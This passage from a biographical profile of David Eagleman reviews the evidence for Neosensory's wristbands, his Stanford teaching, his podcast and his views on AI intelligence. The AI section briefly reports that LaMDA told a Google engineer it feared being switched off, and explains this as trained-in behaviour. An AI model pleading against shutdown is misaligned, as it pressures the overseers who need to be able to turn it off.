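The wristband's four motors are closer still, at just under 2 centimetres, according to Kohler, Perrotta and colleagues (2024) in *Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss*. The wrist may be more sensitive than the lower back. But Zhao, Israr and colleagues, Facebook researchers who studied touch as a way to send language, cite work in which people could reliably identify only two or three vibrating points on the forearm. (Their 2018 paper is *Coding Tactile Symbols for Phonemic Communication*.)

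Neosensory advertised "over 4 billion possible vibration patterns" in a marketing sheet. This figure seems to come from the hardware, since four motors with 256 strength settings each allow about 4.3 billion combinations. People can distinguish only a tiny fraction of them.

People can understand speech through touch under good conditions. In the Tadoma method, dating from the 1930s, people who are deaf and blind rest a hand on a speaker's face and neck to feel the lips, vocal cords and breath. Some become very good at following conversation this way.

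The vest did less well with words. According to Zhao and colleagues, seven people trained on 100 words for 12 days, then recognised 35 to 65 percent of them and 30 percent of new words. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many answers people could choose from, so these scores are hard to judge. They saw some transfer to new words, but concluded that devices that turn sound directly into vibration need a lot of training and don't prepare people well for words they haven't practised. With an older device, worn on the forearm, one person had needed about 80 hours to learn 250 words.

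### Buzz

The first wristband, Buzz, was meant for an easier task than the vest, mainly making deaf people aware of the sounds around them. Newspapers were writing about it in 2019, but Koala's company profile *Neosensory* dates its debut to 2020.

Perrotta, Asgeirsdottir and Eagleman published tests of the wristband in 2021. On each trial, the wearer felt the vibrations for one of 14 everyday sounds and chose among three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Scores rose with practice. The researchers also tested whether deaf and hard-of-hearing people could tell two words apart by touch. Participants were right up to 83 percent of the time when the words were similar and up to 100 percent when they weren't, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Typical scores were presumably lower.

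The tests show that the patterns carry information and that people get better at reading them. But choosing from three answers is much easier than working out what a vibration means on a busy street, where several sounds reach the microphone at once. Eagleman was testing his own company's product, and Perrotta is listed as a Neosensory employee in his later papers.

Eagleman and Perrotta point out that a cochlear implant costs around $100,000 and requires surgery, while a vibrating wristband costs hundreds of dollars. The lower price matters to people who can't get an implant, but the 2021 tests don't show that Buzz can replace one.

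Eagleman also hoped to give people information that no human sense provides. He wore a wristband connected to an infrared sensor and found that he could detect infrared cameras in the dark. In another trial, his team used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to track everyone moving around an office, and sent the information to a vest worn by a blind man. With the vest, he could immediately tell where people and obstacles were and which way to walk.

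The test was unpublished and involved only one person, and it is also weak evidence for Eagleman's ideas about plasticity. If the man needed no practice, his brain didn't have to rewire itself to use the vest. He may have followed the vibrations as directions, as a driver follows a satnav.

### Duo and the tinnitus trial

Neosensory launched Duo in early 2021 for people with tinnitus, who hear ringing or other sounds that have no outside source. Duo was largely a new use for the same hardware. The supplier Oaktree Products sold the small *Neosensory Duo Wristband for Tinnitus* under the product code BUZZ-S. Neosensory later offered all three of its programs as modes in one app.

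Duo is a form of bimodal stimulation, which pairs sound with touch. Earlier devices provided the touch through small electric shocks on the tongue. With Duo, a phone app plays tones for ten minutes a day while the wristband vibrates at a point that depends on each tone's pitch. The four motors can produce 256 such points because, when two neighbouring motors vibrate at the right strengths, the wearer feels one vibration somewhere between them. According to SP Edge, the company said the pairing helps the brain tell real sounds from the ones it generates itself.

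Perrotta, Kohler and Eagleman (2023) tested this in *Bimodal Stimulation for the Reduction of Tinnitus Using Vibration on the Skin*. They recruited 45 adults through an online advertisement and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of tones with the wristband (22 people) or tones alone (23 people). The app centred the tones on the pitch of each person's tinnitus. Participants rated their symptoms on the Tinnitus Functional Index, a questionnaire on which a drop of 13 points counts as clinically meaningful.

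Scores fell by an average of 17.9 points with the wristband and 7.5 without it, a narrowly significant difference statistically (p = .04). The difference was larger among people who started with scores of 50 or more, whose scores fell by 21.8 points with the wristband and 4.6 without it. In a small error, the paper lists 18 people in each of these subgroups, but its other figures fit 18 with the wristband and 16 without.

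This is the best evidence for any Neosensory product because it comes from a randomised trial with a control group. People often seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst and then improve anyway, but that should have happened in both groups. However, the trial can't rule out a placebo effect. The control group received no wristband, so they may have expected less from the treatment, and everyone rated their own symptoms. A better control would have been a wristband whose vibrations didn't match the tones. All three authors worked for Neosensory.

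The company claimed that about 87 percent of Duo users reported an improvement, according to SP Edge. In the trial, a similar 91 percent of people with the wristband improved at least slightly, but so did 52 percent of those who only listened to tones. The company's figure doesn't include that comparison. If "improvement" means a drop of at least 13 points, the trial's figures fall to about 64 percent with the wristband and 30 percent with tones alone.

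### Clarify and the comparison with hearing aids

Clarify followed in 2022. It was for people with high-frequency hearing loss, which is common in old age and makes consonants such as *s* and *t* hard to hear. People with this condition often say they can hear speech but can't understand it.

Clarify used machine learning to detect only four speech sounds, *s*, *t*, *z* and *k*, and assigned each its own vibrating motor. The processor cut the incoming sound into overlapping 32-millisecond slices and passed their main features to a neural network trained to identify the four sounds. When the network detected one, the matching motor vibrated for 80 milliseconds. The wearer was supposed to combine these vibrations with whatever they could still hear.

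The developers trained the network on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks in standard American accents, some of which they re-recorded through the wristband's microphone. In their tests, the network detected 75 percent of the target sounds on average but only 65 percent of *t* sounds, and about one vibration in seven was a false alarm. The vibration started 170 milliseconds after the sound did, by which time a speaker has usually begun the next sound.

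The choice of sounds was also a compromise. Kohler and colleagues had listed the ten consonants that are hardest for older people with hearing loss, but their software was poor at detecting four of them, including *f* and *b*. The wristband did signal *k*, which wasn't on the list.

They then asked 16 people with high-frequency hearing loss, whose average age was 69, to wear Clarify for six weeks. Participants had to spend at least an hour a day listening to speech, for example on television or in podcasts. They wore the wristband for almost 13 hours a day. Every week, they filled in a questionnaire about how often they had trouble following speech in everyday situations, with lower scores meaning less trouble.

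The average score fell from 40.32 to 27.93, a drop of 12.39 points. Kohler and colleagues treat a change of 10 points as clinically relevant. More than two-thirds of the improvement came in the first week, which they attribute to fast learning, but a placebo effect might also explain it. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not test whether participants understood more words. They acknowledge the small sample and the possible placebo effect. All four researchers had ties to Neosensory.

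People with the worst scores at the start improved the most. Kohler and colleagues suggest that they may have had more of the brain's hearing area free to process touch, or more room to improve. Another likely reason is regression to the mean, in which someone who gives an unusually bad score one week tends to give a better one later, with or without a wristband. A control group would have shown how much of the improvement came from regression to the mean.

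The paper also gives the same t value, 2.14, for three comparisons with three different p values, which is impossible. That number is the cut-off for significance in a sample of this size, so it was probably printed in place of the actual results. The error affects the comparisons between people with and without hearing aids, but not the overall improvement.

In its launch announcement, which Age in Place Tech reproduced, Neosensory described Clarify as a wristband that "replaces the need for hearing aids". The company claimed that users were more satisfied with it than people are with hearing aids, and said it planned to take a "meaningful chunk" of the hearing-aid market.

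The study doesn't support the claim about replacing hearing aids. The seven participants without hearing aids improved by 18.45 points, but the study had no similar group that received hearing aids instead. The other nine already had hearing aids and wore Clarify as well. They improved by 7.67 points, a change small enough to be due to chance, although they reported a significant benefit in quiet settings.

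The researchers asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how much Clarify helped and how likely they were to recommend it, but the paper doesn't give the ratings. It quotes one person who found the wristband "very beneficial" and another who was "really unsure" whether it had helped.

### Money and closure

In January 2019 Neosensory announced a $10 million funding round. One published total puts the company's funding at more than $20 million by 2023, which is plausible, but the announcement cited for it accounts for only half of that amount.

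According to its website in June 2025, Neosensory had sold its technology to a larger company and shut down after about a decade. The buyer's name, the price and the reasons for the sale remain unclear. Some web pages, including Eagleman's own, still describe the company as active. In *Can sensory data be fed through unusual sensory channels?*, Eagleman writes that the wristband is "now on wrists all over the world".

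The closure also seems to have ended the research on Duo. A Canadian Audiologist review of bimodal treatments for tinnitus cited one study of the wristband. Neosensory had planned a larger trial, with 200 people, that would again compare tones with the wristband to tones alone. BiotechHunter's *Bimodal Stimulation Using Auditory and Vibrotactile Stimuli for the Mitigation of Tinnitus* listed the trial as due to start on August 31, 2024 and finish three months later. In April 2026, the entry of the same name on ClinicalTrials.Veeva still gave its status as "not yet enrolling".

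## Teaching at Stanford and the Inner Cosmos podcast

Eagleman has taught at Stanford University since he left Baylor in about 2016. According to his Stanford profile, he is an adjunct professor in the psychiatry department's division of public mental health and population sciences. Neosensory had its headquarters next to the university, in Palo Alto, California.

### The Stanford post

Adjunct professors at Stanford are outside the tenured and other regular faculty lines. The Stanford School of Medicine lists them under "Other Titles", along with lecturers and instructors. They can teach courses and graduate seminars and help advise on a thesis, but they can't be a student's main adviser. The school considers the post unsuitable for anyone "whose profession is primarily academic". At Baylor, by contrast, Eagleman had run a laboratory with its own staff and students. His later wristband studies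 came from his company.

Stanford University's current course listing shows Eagleman teaching Brain Plasticity in the autumn and How to Communicate Science in the spring. He also supervises individual students in research and directed reading. His own Stanford page lists two more courses, Literature and the Brain and The Brain and the Law, but neither is in the current listing. The page is out of date (it still lists him as chief executive of Neosensory), so he probably used to teach them.

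### Inner Cosmos

Eagleman's main outlet for communicating science is now *Inner Cosmos*, a podcast about how the brain produces our experience of the world. He started it in 2023 and releases new episodes on Mondays. Episode 7 came out on May 8 of that year and episode 17 ten weeks later, which suggests that the show began at the end of March. *Podcast*, the show's page on his website, listed 178 episodes by late November 2026. Between episode 7 and episode 175, on October 19, 2026, only about a dozen Mondays passed without a new episode. He took one week off for his birthday and re-released episode 7 instead.

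On his Stanford page, Eagleman describes the show as typically a monologue. This fits the early episodes, in which he talks about one question for most of an hour, but by 2026 he was mostly interviewing guests. All five episodes from October 12 to late November 2026 were interviews, and their subjects went well beyond neuroscience. In *Can Evolution Teach AI?* (2026), he asked Athena Aktipis how trillions of cells cooperate as one body, and whether cancer is a kind of cheating. A week later, in *Who Are You When Your Brain Changes?* (2026), he talked to Robert Kolker, who had written a book about frontotemporal dementia, a disease that can change people's personalities without their noticing. Eagleman asked whether people who carry a mutation that causes such changes would want to know. Another guest, the biological engineer Erika DeBenedictis, discussed using microbes to make Mars habitable.

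He still makes some episodes without a guest. In one from August 2026, *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, he asks whether his listeners' grandchildren will prefer a machine to a candidate with a political party and human weaknesses.

*What is consciousness?* (2023), episode 17, shows how he builds a monologue. He starts with the brain's billions of cells, which exchange electrical and chemical signals and somehow produce awareness. Complex interaction among many parts doesn't seem to be enough to explain this, since a laptop also has billions of parts and runs sophisticated algorithms, and presumably it isn't conscious. Eagleman then asks whether a city, another large system of interacting parts, could become conscious. The comparisons make it harder to say what is special about a brain. He also uses ant hills, bluebirds and the memory of a first kiss to present the abstract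 problem through familiar things.

The episode's reading list includes several answers. Francis Crick, whom Eagleman counts among his mentors, argued in *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that a person's mental life is nothing more than the activity of nerve cells and the molecules around them. Giulio Tononi links consciousness to how much information a system integrates. Bernard Baars thinks people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to its parts. Eagleman also lists a 2022 commentary in which he and three colleagues called on researchers to compare such theories and share their data.

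The podcast seems to be popular. Eagleman writes on his Stanford page that it is commonly the top science podcast on Apple's US chart, and that it once ranked ninth among all podcasts. These rankings don't show how many people listen.

### Can a machine understand?

AI has become a regular subject of the show and appears in the titles of three of the five episodes from October and November 2026. Eagleman set out his own view most fully in episode 7, *Is AI truly intelligent?* (2023), released less than six months after ChatGPT.

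He began by arguing that people are too easily impressed. A friend had asked ChatGPT what a capital D looks like if you turn it flat side down and put a J underneath. ChatGPT said an umbrella, which the friend took as proof of three-dimensional reasoning. But psychology teachers have used this puzzle for years and it appears on thousands of web pages, so ChatGPT could have been repeating text from its training data.

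Eagleman explains chatbots' pleas for survival in a similar way. In 2022 a Google programmer, Blake Lemoine, decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient after it told him it was afraid of being turned off. Eagleman points out that a model will learn to say such things if the people who rate its answers during training reward them.

He also relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of instruction books. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the books to copy out symbols in reply. His replies make perfect sense to the people outside, but he understands none of what he writes. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

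Eagleman concludes more cautiously that moving zeros and ones around doesn't seem to be enough for conscious experience. Later in the episode, though, he says that human brains presumably run algorithms too. If so, some systems that run algorithms are conscious, and he would need to explain why a computer couldn't be one of them.

His other evidence was mistakes that AI models had made. OpenAI had published an AI-written summary of the first act of *Romeo and Juliet* that described Romeo as "no longer in love" with Rosaline. In the play, Romeo says he is out of her favour, meaning that he loves her but she doesn't love him. Eagleman, who had studied literature, spotted the error immediately. He also repeated an example from the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who had told ChatGPT that six shirts take six hours to dry in the sun and asked how long thirty would take. ChatGPT answered thirty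 hours. These mistakes are evidence only about the models of the time, and Eagleman acknowledged that newer models had overcome many earlier weaknesses within months.

He thought that AI had already gone far beyond the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In its place he proposed a test of scientific discovery, adapted from another scientist's idea, which he also published as a preprint that May. It divides discoveries into two levels:

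- **Level one** means connecting facts that are already in print but that nobody has put together, perhaps because they are in unrelated journals. Eagleman expected language models to be excellent at this, since they have read far more than any person could.
- **Level two** means imagining a new model of the world and working out whether it could explain the evidence. Einstein did this when he pictured himself catching up with a beam of light.

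Eagleman's example of level two was the free-fall study, in which he devised an experiment to decide between two hypotheses about why time seems to slow down. He said that a machine able to do this kind of science would have matched human intelligence, and that reaching that point might take a week or a century.

The test would be hard to apply, because Eagleman gives no rule for telling the levels apart and expects the boundary to be blurry. If a machine found a mathematical proof that nobody had written down, people could still argue about whether it had passed. The machine couldn't have looked up the answer, but a proof isn't necessarily a new picture of the world, and finding one doesn't involve designing an experiment.

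Eagleman opened the episode by asking whether ChatGPT has a private inner life, but his test measures only intelligence, so even a clear pass wouldn't show that a machine feels anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If so, a machine could match Einstein without experiencing anything. Eagleman has argued elsewhere that the possibility of conscious AI is worth discussing, according to TheTVDB's listing for *When Will the Machines Come Alive?*, an episode of the series *AI IRL*.

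He was much more definite in an undated remark that the Creative Thinking Project published, saying that AI might know what it is to be human in another 500 years, but that it "won't happen in our lifetimes". He still refers listeners to his 2023 test, which he included in the notes for *How quickly does AI become smarter than humanity?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the summer of 2026.

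Some of his guests approach the subject differently. In *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik proposed thinking of AI as a cultural technology, like the printing press, rather than an intelligent agent. On that view, it gives people a new way to use what others have written, and asking whether it has a mind is a mistake. In *What do babies, animals, and AI have in common?*, Eagleman and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed how to tell whether a machine that gives the right answer got there in the right way. This is also the main difficulty with Eagleman's own test, because people can't tell from a discovery alone how the machine made it.

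In autumn 2026, Eagleman put more practical questions to two guests. One was Steven Johnson, who writes about the history of innovation and helped create Gemini Notebook, an AI research tool. Eagleman asked him whether a machine that remembers everything you have worked on and suggests the next connection is still a tool or has become part of your mind. He also asked who deserves the credit when the AI supplies the crucial link. Finding such a link might be only a level-one discovery under Eagleman's 2023 test, but it could be the most important step for the person writing the book or paper.

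The next guest was the futurist Jamie Metzl, author of *The AI Ten Commandments*. Eagleman and Metzl discussed whether AI could find flaws in human moral reasoning that people can't see, even if it doesn't really know what ethics means. Eagleman asked how someone who receives moral advice that feels wrong could know whether the machine was mistaken or they were.

### Other current work

Eagleman is also co-founder and chief scientific officer of BrainCheck, which makes software for detecting cognitive changes linked to dementia or concussion. According to his Stanford page, thousands of doctors' offices and hospital systems use it. In 2025 he and a student launched Memory Plus, which uses AI to write trivia cards about the time and place a person grew up in. They hope that bringing back specific memories will help combat dementia. He and the producers Matt Tauber and Adam Fratto run Cognito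 Film, a company they launched in 2023 to make films and television about science. He was earlier a scientific adviser to HBO's *Westworld*, a drama about lifelike robots in a theme park, and the series featured Neosensory's technology.
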